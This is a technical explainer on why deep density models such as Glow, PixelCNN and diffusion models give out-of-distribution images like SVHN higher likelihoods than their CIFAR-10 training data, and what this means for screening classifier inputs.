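# Why density estimators give high likelihood to out-of-distribution images, and what this means for overconfident classifiers

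## What density models and classifiers compute

An image classifier takes an image and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. The list usually has no entry for "none of these", so a network trained on animals and vehicles still returns class probabilities for a photograph of a house number, and one of them may be high. Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, identified inputs that differ significantly from the training data as an important source of error in neural networks. He described a procedure for measuring how novel an input is and tested it on a network that monitored oil flow in pipelines. Later researchers credit him with a safeguard that pairs the classifier with a second model, which estimates the density p(x) of the training inputs. The system makes no prediction where p(x) is low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do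 Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, explain that the classifier probably had too few training examples in that region to decide reliably.

*Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems* (Smyth, 1993) paired a model of input density with a classifier for fault monitoring, where engineers rarely have examples of every fault in advance. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) describes the modern method, which fits a density model to in-distribution data, uses that data to set a likelihood threshold, and labels any input below the threshold as out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning drawn from another distribution. This method often fails on images because density models give many unfamiliar images higher likelihoods than familiar ones.

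### Density and likelihood

A probability density is a nonnegative function p(x) whose integral over a region is the probability that x falls in that region. Its value at a single point is not a probability and can exceed 1. For example, a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.1 has a density of 10 throughout that interval. Density also depends on the units. Rescaling pixel values from the range 0–256 to the range 0–1 multiplies the density of an image with d pixel values by 256^d, although the image is as common as before. A density value is therefore informative only when compared with other densities in the same units.

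Training a density model means choosing its parameters so that its density, p_model, comes close to the density that produced the data, p_data. The usual measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p_data ‖ p_model) = average over x from p_data of [log p_data(x) − log p_model(x)]

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Its first term, minus the entropy of p_data, doesn't depend on the model, so the only way to shrink the divergence is to raise the average of log p_model(x) over p_data. Nobody knows p_data, but the training images are a sample from it, so their average log-likelihood estimates the true average. Maximum likelihood training maximizes this estimate.

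Maximum likelihood penalizes a model heavily for giving almost no density to an image that does occur, but only indirectly for placing density where there are no data. Because the density must integrate to one, any mass placed there leaves less for the training images. In *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) fitted a single Gaussian to data from a mixture of Gaussians. The maximum likelihood fit avoided very low density at any data point and put a lot of its mass in regions without data.

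### Bits per dimension

Log-likelihoods of images are large and awkward numbers, so most papers divide them by the size of the image. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has three colour channels and therefore 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values, each an integer from 0 to 255. The score in bits per dimension (BPD) is

BPD = −log₂ p(x) / 3,072

and a lower score means a higher likelihood. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the 256 levels gives each value a probability of 1/256, or 2⁻⁸, and scores exactly 8 BPD on every image. Van den Oord, Kalchbrenner and Kavukcuoglu (2016), in *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks*, point out a concrete reading: BPD is the number of bits that a compression scheme built on the model would need for each colour value, apart from a small overhead.

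On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the uniform guess scores 8.00 BPD, a multivariate Gaussian 4.70, and their best network 3.00. By October 2025, the best CIFAR-10 score listed in *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (Shen, Gan and Ling, 2025) was 2.35. Small differences in BPD correspond to very large likelihood ratios. A difference of one BPD between two 32 × 32 colour images is 3,072 bits, which makes one image about 10⁹²⁵ times as likely as the other.

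Stored pixel values are whole numbers, so a continuous density model can raise its likelihood without limit, even on test images, by putting ever narrower spikes of density on those numbers. The standard remedy is dequantization, which adds random noise between 0 and 1 to every pixel value before the model processes the image. Theis and colleagues show that with uniform noise, the average log-density of the noisy images is a lower bound on the average log-probability that the matching discrete model gives to the original images. This lets researchers compare continuous models with discrete ones.

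A model can have a good BPD even if almost all of its samples are worthless. Theis and colleagues mix an excellent density model with noise so that 99 samples in 100 are noise. The mixture's density at every image is at least one hundredth of the good model's, so its log-likelihood is lower by at most log 100, which is 4.61 in natural-log units or about 6.6 bits. Spread over 3,072 values, that is about 0.002 BPD, too little to notice in a table of results.

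### How four kinds of model yield a likelihood

Autoregressive models rest on the chain rule of probability. They put the pixel values in a fixed order, row by row and within each pixel red, green, blue, and write

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x₃₀₇₂ | x₁, …, x₃₀₇₁)

A network outputs each factor as 256 probabilities, one per level. The exact likelihood of an image is the product of the probabilities the network assigns to its actual values. PixelCNN, the convolutional version that van den Oord and colleagues introduced, uses masks to block every connection from later values to earlier ones, so no factor depends on the value it predicts. It can evaluate all the factors of a given image at once, but it generates a new image one value at a time.

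A variational autoencoder (VAE) assumes that each image arises from a hidden vector z, drawn from a simple distribution p(z), which a decoder network turns into a distribution over images p(x | z). The likelihood p(x) is then an average of p(x | z) over every possible z, and no one can compute that for a deep network. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, therefore added an encoder, q(z | x), that proposes plausible hidden vectors for a given image, and derived a lower bound:

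log p(x) ≥ average over z from q(z | x) of [log p(x, z) − log q(z | x)]

The gap between the two sides is the KL divergence of the encoder's distribution from the true distribution of z given x. A VAE's reported likelihood is usually this bound, so a low value can come from an unlikely image or from a poor encoder.

A normalizing flow is an invertible network f that maps an image x to a vector z = f(x) of the same length, trained so that z follows a simple distribution, usually a standard Gaussian. Its likelihood comes from the change-of-variables formula:

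log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The first term is the Gaussian log-density at z, the point to which f maps the image. The second is the log-determinant of the Jacobian, the matrix of all partial derivatives of f, and measures how much f stretches or shrinks volume around x. In one dimension, if f(x) = 2x, a small interval around x becomes an interval twice as wide around z. Both intervals must contain the same probability, so the density at x is twice the density at z. In *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference*, Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) also explain the formula as conservation of probability mass under warping.

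For 3,072 values the Jacobian has more than nine million entries, and computing the determinant of an arbitrary matrix that size for every image would be too slow. Many flows avoid this computation by using coupling layers. Each layer splits its input in two, copies one half unchanged, and feeds that half to a network that outputs a scale and a shift for every value in the other half. The layer is easy to invert, and its log-determinant is the sum of the log-scales. Glow, a flow that Kingma and Dhariwal published in 2018, uses coupling layers and achieves 3.35 BPD on CIFAR-10. It appears in many OOD experiments because its likelihoods are exact and researchers can inspect the two terms separately.

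Diffusion models are based on a process that repeatedly adds a little Gaussian noise to an image until only noise remains. A network learns to reverse this process by estimating the score at each noise level. The score is the gradient of the log-density of the noisy images, and it points towards more probable ones. Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, showed that the random process has a deterministic counterpart, an ordinary differential equation (ODE) that gives the same distribution at every noise level. The ODE maps each image to one noise vector and back, so it is a continuous-time normalizing flow, and its exact likelihood can be computed by change of variables. Their best model scored 2.99 BPD on CIFAR-10.

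*Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (2021) notes that training on that exact likelihood takes a lot of computation, because every optimization step requires running an ODE solver. Much of the field uses bounds instead. Shen and colleagues derive an upper bound on −log p(x) that is the sum of two terms. The first is a term for the fully noised image and does not depend on the network, and the second is the network's squared error in estimating the score, accumulated over all noise levels. An image therefore gets a high likelihood if the network removes noise from it accurately.

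### What a classifier outputs

A density model describes x. A classifier describes only the label y given x, written p(y | x). Its last layer computes one raw number per class, the logit a_k, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p(y = k | x) = exp(a_k) / Σ_j exp(a_j)

Softmax converts logits of 5, 2 and 0 into probabilities of about 0.95, 0.05 and 0.01. Logits of −95, −98 and −100 give the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The classifier's confidence is the largest class probability. Training minimizes the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p(correct class | x) over the training set. This is maximum likelihood applied to labels instead of images.

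Bishop (1995), in *Neural Networks*, describes a use for it, the reject option: pick a threshold, classify when the confidence reaches it, and otherwise leave the case to, say, a human expert. That catches inputs in regions where classes overlap. It need not catch novel ones, for a reason visible in Bayes' rule:

p(y | x) = p(x | y) p(y) / p(x)

Dividing by p(x) cancels any factor that the densities of all the classes share. Suppose two classes are equally common and an image is a thousand times as likely under "cat" as under "truck". The correct probability of "cat" is 0.999, whether the image is ordinary or so odd that both densities are tiny. A density estimate could show how unusual the image is, which the class probabilities leave out. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, treats density models as suitable novelty rejectors, separate from the classifier.

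One could also build the classifier from density models, one per class, using Bayes' rule. People usually don't because, as Kingma and Welling (2019) explain in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, generative models make stronger assumptions about the data, and these are almost always somewhat wrong, so with enough labelled examples a network trained directly on p(y | x) typically makes fewer errors.

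### Calibration, AUROC and the datasets

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, meaning that 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. It is overconfident if its accuracy is lower than its confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is calculated by sorting predictions into bins by confidence and averaging the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the bin's share of the predictions. For example, if one bin has 600 predictions with a mean confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 90%, and the other has 400 with 70% and 60%, the ECE is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 percentage points. Calculating the ECE requires correct labels, so an ECE measured on familiar test images doesn't indicate how confident the classifier will be on images that belong to none of the classes.

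The usual measure of OOD detection is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a score, such as the likelihood, ranks a randomly chosen in-distribution image above a randomly chosen OOD image. Perfect ranking gives an AUROC of 100%, and random scores give 50% on average. Below 50%, the OOD image ranks higher more often than not. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it needs no threshold and is the same for densities and log-densities.

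In most experiments the OOD images come from another public dataset. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), for instance, tests models trained on CIFAR-10 against six others, among them CIFAR-100, MNIST and SVHN. Six datasets recur in this literature:

- CIFAR-10 holds 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles, 50,000 of them for training.
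- CIFAR-100 has photographs of the same size and style in 100 narrower classes.
- SVHN (Street View House Numbers) consists of 32 × 32 colour crops of digits from house fronts.
- MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits in greyscale, 28 × 28 pixels each.
- FashionMNIST copies MNIST's format with pictures of clothing, shoes and bags.
- CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces, which experimenters shrink to the size they need.

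Densities over different numbers of pixel values have different units, so experimenters compare datasets whose images are the same size. They therefore usually pair FashionMNIST with MNIST, and CIFAR-10 with SVHN.

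## Experiments in which unfamiliar images received higher likelihoods

Nalisnick and colleagues tested whether a density model could screen a classifier's inputs. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and computed the likelihoods of test images from CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They repeated the experiment with a Glow trained on FashionMNIST, using MNIST as the unfamiliar dataset. They made the model smaller than the original to fit it on one GPU, and this raised its bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 by about 0.1. They expected lower likelihoods for SVHN and MNIST because neither model had trained on those images.

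| Glow trained on | Images scored | Average BPD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, training set | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, test set | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN, test set | 2.389 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, training set | 2.902 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, test set | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST, test set | 1.833 |

Lower bits per dimension (BPD) means higher likelihood, so both models gave the unfamiliar images higher likelihoods than the familiar ones. On average, Glow gave SVHN images higher likelihoods than even its own training images. Histograms of the individual scores showed the whole SVHN set shifted towards higher likelihood, so a few extreme images did not cause the result.

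### The size of the gap

Glow's averages of 3.464 BPD on CIFAR-10 test images and 2.389 BPD on house numbers differ by 1.075 BPD, or about 3,300 bits over the 3,072 pixel values in an image. A compression scheme built on this Glow would need roughly 10,640 bits for an average CIFAR-10 test image and 7,340 for an average house number. A difference of 3,300 bits makes the house number's likelihood about 10⁹⁹⁴ times higher. The FashionMNIST model's gap is 1.125 BPD, or 882 bits over 784 pixel values.

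The factor of 10⁹⁹⁴ is a ratio of densities, so it doesn't mean that Glow would generate house numbers that much more often than animals and vehicles. Glow's samples look like its training images. Density has to be multiplied by volume to give a probability, and a model's typical set, which contains almost all of its probability, need not include its points of highest density. The factor matters for a likelihood threshold, because a threshold low enough to accept most CIFAR-10 images will also accept nearly all of SVHN.

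A Glow trained on SVHN scores 2.057 BPD on SVHN's test set, which is about 1,020 fewer bits per image than the CIFAR-10 model uses. But SVHN's house numbers are simpler than CIFAR-10's images and take far fewer bits under either model, so the CIFAR-10 model still gives them higher likelihoods.

### Controls

Nalisnick and colleagues found the same inversion in models other than Glow and with other training data. It appeared in RealNVP, an earlier coupling-layer flow, and in a PixelCNN and a VAE, which compute likelihoods quite differently. A Glow trained on CelebA gave higher likelihoods to SVHN than to faces. A Glow trained on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, gave higher likelihoods to SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than to ImageNet, by a wide margin for SVHN and a modest one for the other two.

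Swapping the training and unfamiliar datasets restored the expected order. A Glow model trained on SVHN gave lower likelihoods to CIFAR-10 than to SVHN, and one trained on MNIST gave lower likelihoods to FashionMNIST than to MNIST.

Artificial images produced the largest differences. The CIFAR-10 model scored a uniform grey image, with every pixel value set to 128, at 0.589 BPD, far below any dataset's average. It scored random images at 15.773 BPD, almost twice the 8 BPD that results from assigning equal probability to every pixel value. The FashionMNIST model scored an all-black image at 0.339 BPD and random images at 8.686. Both models therefore gave random images low likelihoods, but gave a blank image a higher likelihood than they gave real photographs on average.

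Averaging the likelihoods of five Glows, each trained from a different starting point, left the gap almost unchanged, which suggests that an unlucky training run did not cause it. Stopping the training early would not have helped either, because SVHN had the better BPD throughout.

In the remaining control, the team plotted the two terms of a flow's likelihood separately. The Gaussian log-density of the noise vector z was slightly lower for SVHN, mostly as expected, but the log-determinant was clearly higher and outweighed it. This suggested that the log-determinant was responsible for SVHN's higher likelihood. There was also a theoretical reason to suspect it, because maximizing the log-determinant rewards a network for reacting strongly to small changes in the image, a sensitivity that many established training penalties discourage.

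"Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?" tested whether the log-determinant caused this ranking by training a constant-volume Glow on CIFAR-10. Its coupling layers shift values but never scale them, and its 1×1 convolutions mix the colour channels at each pixel using the same matrix for every image. The log-determinant is therefore the same for every image and can't affect the ranking. SVHN images still received higher likelihoods than the CIFAR-10 training images.

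### The variance analysis

The constant-volume model is simple enough for an approximate calculation. Nalisnick and colleagues asked when a second distribution q gets a higher average log-likelihood than the training distribution p*. They replaced log p(x) with its second-order Taylor expansion around a point x₀ and assumed that both distributions have x₀ as their mean. The linear term then vanishes, leaving

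average of log p over q − average of log p over p* ≈ ½ Tr[H (Σ_q − Σ_p*)]

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of log p at x₀, the Σs are the two covariance matrices, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. In a constant-volume flow the log-determinant has no curvature, so H comes entirely from the Gaussian density of z. If the covariance matrices are also diagonal, which means that different pixel values don't vary together, the difference becomes

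−(1/2σ²) · Σ_c α_c² (V_q,c − V_p*,c)

where σ² is the variance of the Gaussian, α_c is a number computed from the convolution weights for colour channel c, and V_c is the variance in that channel summed over all 1,024 pixel positions, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1. The measured values of V are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. Substituting them gives

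(1/2σ²) · (12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²)

Squares can't be negative, so the formula predicts a likelihood at least as high for SVHN whatever weights the network has learned. That fits the finding that neither ensembles nor early stopping removed the gap.

A one-dimensional example shows why variance matters. The log-density of a standard Gaussian is a constant minus x²/2. Data centred on zero with a variance of 1 have an average log-density 0.5 below the constant. With a variance of 0.8, the average is only 0.4 below it, because the data lie closer to the peak. The paper says that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, meaning that it has about the same mean and a smaller variance.

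Two other observations are consistent with this account. ImageNet has the highest variance of the colour datasets, and the model trained on ImageNet gave higher likelihoods to SVHN and the CIFAR sets than to ImageNet. The team also reduced the variance of CIFAR-10 and SVHN images by moving their pixel values towards 128, and the likelihoods rose as the images became greyer.

The assumptions are strong, though. A second-order expansion is accurate only near x₀, and individual photographs lie far from the average image. The means are only roughly equal, differing by as much as just under 38 levels out of 256. A diagonal covariance matrix ignores the strong correlation between neighbouring pixels in photographs. The derivation also counts only the convolution weights in the flow's derivatives and leaves out how the shifts depend on the image, which amounts to treating the model as a Gaussian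 over pixels. Replacing the Gaussian density of z with another log-concave density, such as a Laplace, wouldn't change the sign. However, the formula doesn't cover flows that scale their inputs, such as the standard Glow.

A later experiment suggests that variance poorly predicts the likelihoods a standard Glow assigns. Kim and Yoon added Gaussian noise to SVHN images and scored them with a Glow trained on CIFAR-10. Once the noise had a standard deviation above about 0.01, the AUROC rose close to 100%, which means the order had reversed and nearly all the noisy SVHN images now received lower likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images. Yet even the strongest noise they tried, at 0.02, adds only about 0.4 to each channel's summed variance, so SVHN's variance remains much smaller than CIFAR-10's. The variance formula explains the likelihoods of a simplified flow, but something more sensitive to fine detail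 must determine those of the full Glow.

### Independent reports and a dissent

Other groups found the same problem at about the same time. Hyunsun Choi and Eric Jang reported in 2018 that Glow gives SVHN higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues found that PixelCNN++, an improved version of PixelCNN, couldn't reliably detect outliers. They reduced the problem by showing the model outliers during training.

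As a remedy, Choi and Jang proposed WAIC, a score that takes the average log-likelihood over several models and subtracts the variance between them, on the theory that the models' likelihoods vary more for unfamiliar images. Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021), in *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*, list a published AUROC of 100% for WAIC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Later tests produced much lower AUROCs. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) gives 14.3% for five Glow models. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, measured 33.2% with five newer models and found that the likelihoods varied between models about as much for familiar images as for unfamiliar ones.

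*Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) disputes the basic finding. It tests several density models newer than Glow on the same two pairs of datasets and reports that the familiar test images always have an average log-likelihood at least as high as that of the unfamiliar ones. Its main measure, how well a logistic regression separates the two datasets by likelihood, is weaker evidence than those averages, because a regression trained on labelled examples of both can separate them just as well when the unfamiliar images have the higher likelihoods. Later tests on CIFAR-10 and SVHN have mostly contradicted the paper's conclusion.

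### Models from 2020 to 2026

Average BPD shows how far apart two datasets' likelihoods are but not how much they overlap, so later papers usually report the AUROC. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports an AUROC of 6.4% for Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against SVHN. This means that a random CIFAR-10 image receives a higher likelihood than a random SVHN image about one time in sixteen.

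Autoregressive models do little better. Zhang and colleagues trained a PixelCNN that reached 3.12 BPD on CIFAR-10, clearly better than the 2018 Glow, and 2.13 on SVHN. Its AUROC was 11.3%. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, obtained 6.3% with a normalizing flow and 6.4% with a diffusion model that works on pixels. Kim and Yoon measured 2.6% with ResFlow, a 2019 flow that makes residual networks invertible by limiting how much each layer can stretch its input.

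Flow matching, one of the newer ways to train a continuous-time flow, draws a straight line from a random noise vector to a training image and trains a network to predict the direction of travel at points along the line. The likelihood then comes from change of variables, as for a diffusion model's ODE. Bomatter and colleagues trained such a model on CIFAR-10 as a baseline for their own detection method, Signal in the Noise. Its log-likelihood had an AUROC of 10.5% against SVHN (95% confidence interval 10.0% to 11.0%). The same kind of model trained on CelebA scored 17.9% against SVHN.

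The table gives AUROCs for raw likelihood, in per cent. The first dataset in each pair is the training set, and values below 50 mean that the unfamiliar images tended to receive higher likelihoods than the familiar ones.

| Model | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | CIFAR-10 / CelebA | SVHN / CIFAR-10 | FashionMNIST / MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow (*Density of States Estimation*, 2020) | 6.4 | 91.4 | 99.0 | – |
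| PixelCNN (Zhang and colleagues, 2021) | 11.3 | 60.2 | – | 7.4 |
| Normalizing flow (Kamkari and colleagues, 2024) | 6.3 | 39.1 | 98.7 | 7.3 |
| Diffusion model (Kamkari and colleagues, 2024) | 6.4 | 36.0 | 99.6 | 24.0 |
| ResFlow (Kim and Yoon, 2026) | 2.6 | 63.5 | 99.7 | 88.0 |
| Flow matching (Bomatter and colleagues, 2026) | 10.5 | 49.6 | 98.0 | – |

Flows built on transformers, the architecture behind large language models, now fit images much better than Glow. *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced TarFlow, which splits an image into patches and uses transformers to compute a shift and a scale for each patch from the patches before it. On 64 × 64 ImageNet images, TarFlow scores 2.99 BPD, compared with 3.81 for Glow. This measures its fit to images from the training distribution, not how it would rank SVHN. PixelCNN's better fit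 to CIFAR-10 came with much the same inversion, so TarFlow's better fit may not prevent it.

Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that flows for speech synthesis can also give unfamiliar inputs high likelihoods.

### Pairs on which likelihood works

Likelihood detects unfamiliar images very well for some pairs of datasets. Every model in the table that was trained on SVHN scores at least 98% at separating CIFAR-10 from SVHN. Models trained on MNIST do about as well against FashionMNIST. Kamkari and colleagues report 100% for their flow and 99.6% for their diffusion model, and Kim and Yoon report 97.9% for ResFlow. In *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 detects random noise perfectly and scores 79.4% against ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32 ×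 32 pixels. It scores 52.0%, just above chance, against CIFAR-100, whose photographs are similar to CIFAR-10's.

For other pairs, the results depend on the model. FashionMNIST against MNIST was one of the two original failures, and three models in the table fail on it, but ResFlow reaches 88.0%. A VAE in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* reaches 93.1%, although the 2018 VAE gave MNIST higher likelihoods. Results for CIFAR-10 against CelebA range from 36.0% to 91.4%, partly, perhaps, because researchers prepare the faces differently. Bomatter and colleagues cite a diffusion-based detector whose AUROC on this pair fell from 99.9% to 50.2% when its developers shrank the faces to CIFAR-10's size instead of enlarging the CIFAR-10 images. The AUROC was higher with enlarged images because enlarging makes them blurry, and blur is easy to detect.

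Replacing pixels with another input representation can also help. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports AUROCs of 86.9% and 88.5% for a diffusion model fitted to latent vectors on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, where Glow was near chance.

A single model can give damaged copies of familiar images lower or higher likelihoods than the originals, depending on the damage. Bomatter and colleagues used a flow's likelihoods to distinguish CIFAR-10 test images from copies with 19 kinds of synthetic damage. The AUROC rounded to 100% for Gaussian noise and several other kinds of noise, but it was 20% for Gaussian blur and 19% for reduced contrast. The two low scores mean that the flow usually gave blurred and low-contrast images higher likelihoods than clean ones. The average AUROC over all 19 kinds of damage was 59%.

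## Why high-dimensional densities are hard to estimate

One possible reason for these rankings is that nobody can accurately estimate a density over 3,072 pixel values from the images available. Kernel density estimation, the classical method, shows how severe the problem is. It places a small smooth bump of probability on each of the n training points and averages the bumps. Their width h, called the bandwidth, has to balance two errors. Wide bumps blur the density, and if the density has bounded second derivatives, the squared error from blurring grows as h⁴. Narrow bumps make the estimate depend on which points happened to be in the sample, an error of about 1/(n·h^d) in d dimensions. Carnegie Mellon's *Density Estimation*, a set of lecture notes, balances the two by making h proportional to n^(−1/(4+d)), so that

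mean squared error ∝ n^(−4/(4+d))

The notes also give a matching lower bound: no estimator of any kind has a faster rate over this whole class of densities.

Halving the error therefore takes 2^((4+d)/4) times as much data, which is about 2.4 times as much in one dimension. For a CIFAR-10 image, with d = 3,072, the factor is 2^769, or roughly 10²³¹. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, fewer than 2¹⁶. Increasing n from 1 to 50,000 lowers n^(−4/3076) by 1.4%.

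Density estimation becomes hard well below the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. *The curse of dimensionality*, titled after the statisticians' term for the growth in required sample size, tabulates how many points give the same error bound as 100 points in one dimension. Matching that bound requires 631 points in three dimensions, 10,000 in six, and 63,096 in eight, which is already more than CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The number grows this quickly because an estimator with bandwidth h averages over a volume that scales as h^d in d dimensions. Even splitting each pixel value's range into only a dark half and a light half divides the space of images into 2^3072 cells, and 50,000 images can occupy at most 50,000 of them.

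Assuming a smoother density has limited benefit in high dimensions. With β bounded derivatives the rate becomes n^(−2β/(2β+d)), so matching the one-dimensional rate at d = 3,072 would take 6,144 derivatives instead of two. *Minimax density estimation for growing dimension* (2017) shows that the error can still vanish if the dimension increases with the sample size n, but only if it increases slightly slower than log n.

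Photographs are easier than the worst case these rates describe. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) points out that data with many dimensions often have a simple low-dimensional structure, such as a curve or a surface, and advises never ignoring it. The Carnegie Mellon notes call precise estimation in high dimensions "hopeless", so their goal is only to find the regions that contain most of the probability. A model that finds these regions can generate good samples, but a likelihood threshold also depends on the density's values everywhere else.

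### Assumptions in place of examples

The crudest way around the curse of dimensionality is to treat all the pixel values as independent, which replaces one problem in 3,072 dimensions with 3,072 problems in one dimension. This biases the estimate, because pixels aren't independent. Deep models make better assumptions. A convolutional network such as PixelCNN applies the same filters at every position, so each image supplies 1,024 examples of how a pixel relates to its surroundings, and CIFAR-10 supplies 51 million. These examples overlap heavily, but there are enough of them for a network to learn rules that also hold for new photographs. This is why Glow's training and test scores on CIFAR-10 are close.

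A kernel estimate falls towards zero away from the training points, and it is exactly zero far enough away if the bumps have finite width. A deep network's density need not fall in this way. A model trained on CIFAR-10 assigns a density to an image of a house number by applying rules it learned from images of animals and vehicles. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, argue that the assumptions built into a model, or its inductive biases, influence OOD detection far more than the training objective does.

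### What maximum likelihood leaves open

Maximum likelihood averages over training images alone, so only the requirement that the density integrate to one discourages density on house numbers, and that constraint is very weak. If a model puts one ten-thousandth of its probability on house numbers, removing all of it and spreading it proportionally over everything else would raise the log-likelihood of each training image by 0.00014 bits. Adding density there also has little effect on the log-likelihood of training images. A mixture of 99% the CIFAR-10 Glow and 1% a Glow trained on SVHN has a log-likelihood at most 0.0145 bits lower than the CIFAR-10 Glow's on any CIFAR-10 image, in the training set or the test set, so a researcher couldn't tell the two apart by their likelihoods on held-out photographs. Yet the mixture gives house numbers almost the same average log-likelihood as the SVHN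 model does, about 1,000 bits per image more than the CIFAR-10 Glow alone.

Kirichenko and colleagues prove a more extreme version. For any bounded density, any finite training set and any finite list of other images, there is another density with the same values on the training set and arbitrarily high values on the other images. The proof draws a ball around each training image, small enough that all the balls together contain at most half the probability. It leaves the density inside the balls unchanged and moves the remaining probability, at least half, into a region around the other images. If that region has volume 1/(2c), the density there is at least c. The construction is artificial, since it gives zero density to most test photographs. Unlike the mixture, it would fail a check on held-out data.

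*Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) points out that the held-out data researchers use to select models also come from the training distribution. In its one-dimensional example, which is similar to one from Theis and colleagues, the fitted Gaussian has its highest density at a value that is very unusual in the data.

Although training leaves so much open, the five Glows that Nalisnick and colleagues trained from different starting points gave the same result on SVHN. One might have expected more variation, since *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) argues that many density models are plausible given the same data, and that a single fitted model hides how much they differ. The architecture and the training procedure seem to lead to the same result each time. Kirichenko and colleagues found that RealNVP,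 trained on the raw pixels of CIFAR-10, CelebA or SVHN, gave SVHN the highest likelihoods in all three cases.

RealNVP has enough capacity to assign low likelihood to out-of-distribution images. When trained to raise the likelihood of one dataset and lower that of another, it separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN, and FashionMNIST from MNIST, regardless of which dataset in each pair was meant to have the higher likelihood. Ordinary training includes no examples whose likelihood should fall.

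### Small errors over thousands of pixels

A log-likelihood is a sum over pixel values, so errors accumulate. If a model overestimates the probability of each value in an image by 0.7%, or 0.01 bits, the errors over 3,072 values add up to 31 bits, and the image's likelihood is 1.8 billion times too high. Independent errors of the same size but random sign would mostly cancel, leaving a typical total of about half a bit. Errors are harmful when they have the same sign across a whole image, which may happen when a model applies one set of rules at every position.

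The likelihood gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN, however, averages more than one bit per pixel value, which is too large to come from tiny errors adding up. Something must substantially favour house numbers at each pixel, and that advantage then accumulates over all the pixels.

### Likelihoods on tabular data

If high dimension and correlation between pixels cause the problem, likelihood should work better on data with fewer and less correlated features. Kirichenko and colleagues tested flows on two tabular datasets, and the OOD records received lower likelihoods on average. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) ran a much larger test in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, using all 47 tabular datasets in ADBench, a collection of anomaly-detection problems. Most of these datasets have fewer than 100 features.

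A low AUROC could mean only that a dataset is difficult, so they judged the flow against other detectors. Under their definition, a counterintuitive failure occurs when two conditions hold:

- The share of comparison detectors with a higher AUROC than the flow exceeds a threshold β.
- The smallest margin by which any of those detectors beats the flow exceeds a threshold γ.

Glow's 6.4% on CIFAR-10 against SVHN qualifies easily, because other methods exceed 90%.

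The flow was NICE, a constant-volume model built here from fully connected layers. It was trained on half of each dataset's normal records and tested on the other half plus all the anomalies. Thirteen baselines, six classical and seven deep, used the same data. Each method used one group of settings for all datasets, chosen for its mean AUROC on those same datasets, so every method's absolute scores are somewhat inflated.

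The flow's likelihood had the highest mean AUROC of the fourteen methods, 85.75%, followed by a deep detector called DRL at 83.63%. The flow ranked ninth or lower on only 6% of the datasets. No dataset met the definition of a counterintuitive failure with β between 8/13 and 12/13 and γ between 0.3 and 0.6, or with γ as low as 0.002.

The definition is lenient, because a failure doesn't count if even one baseline only barely beats the flow. On yeast, the flow's worst dataset, its AUROC was 46.5%, a true inversion. Seven baselines did better, one by only 0.02 percentage points, so yeast didn't qualify. But the main finding doesn't depend on the definition. Yeast was the only one of the 47 datasets where the flow's AUROC fell below 50%, and eight baselines also fell below 50% there. No baseline beat the flow by more than 17 percentage points on any dataset.

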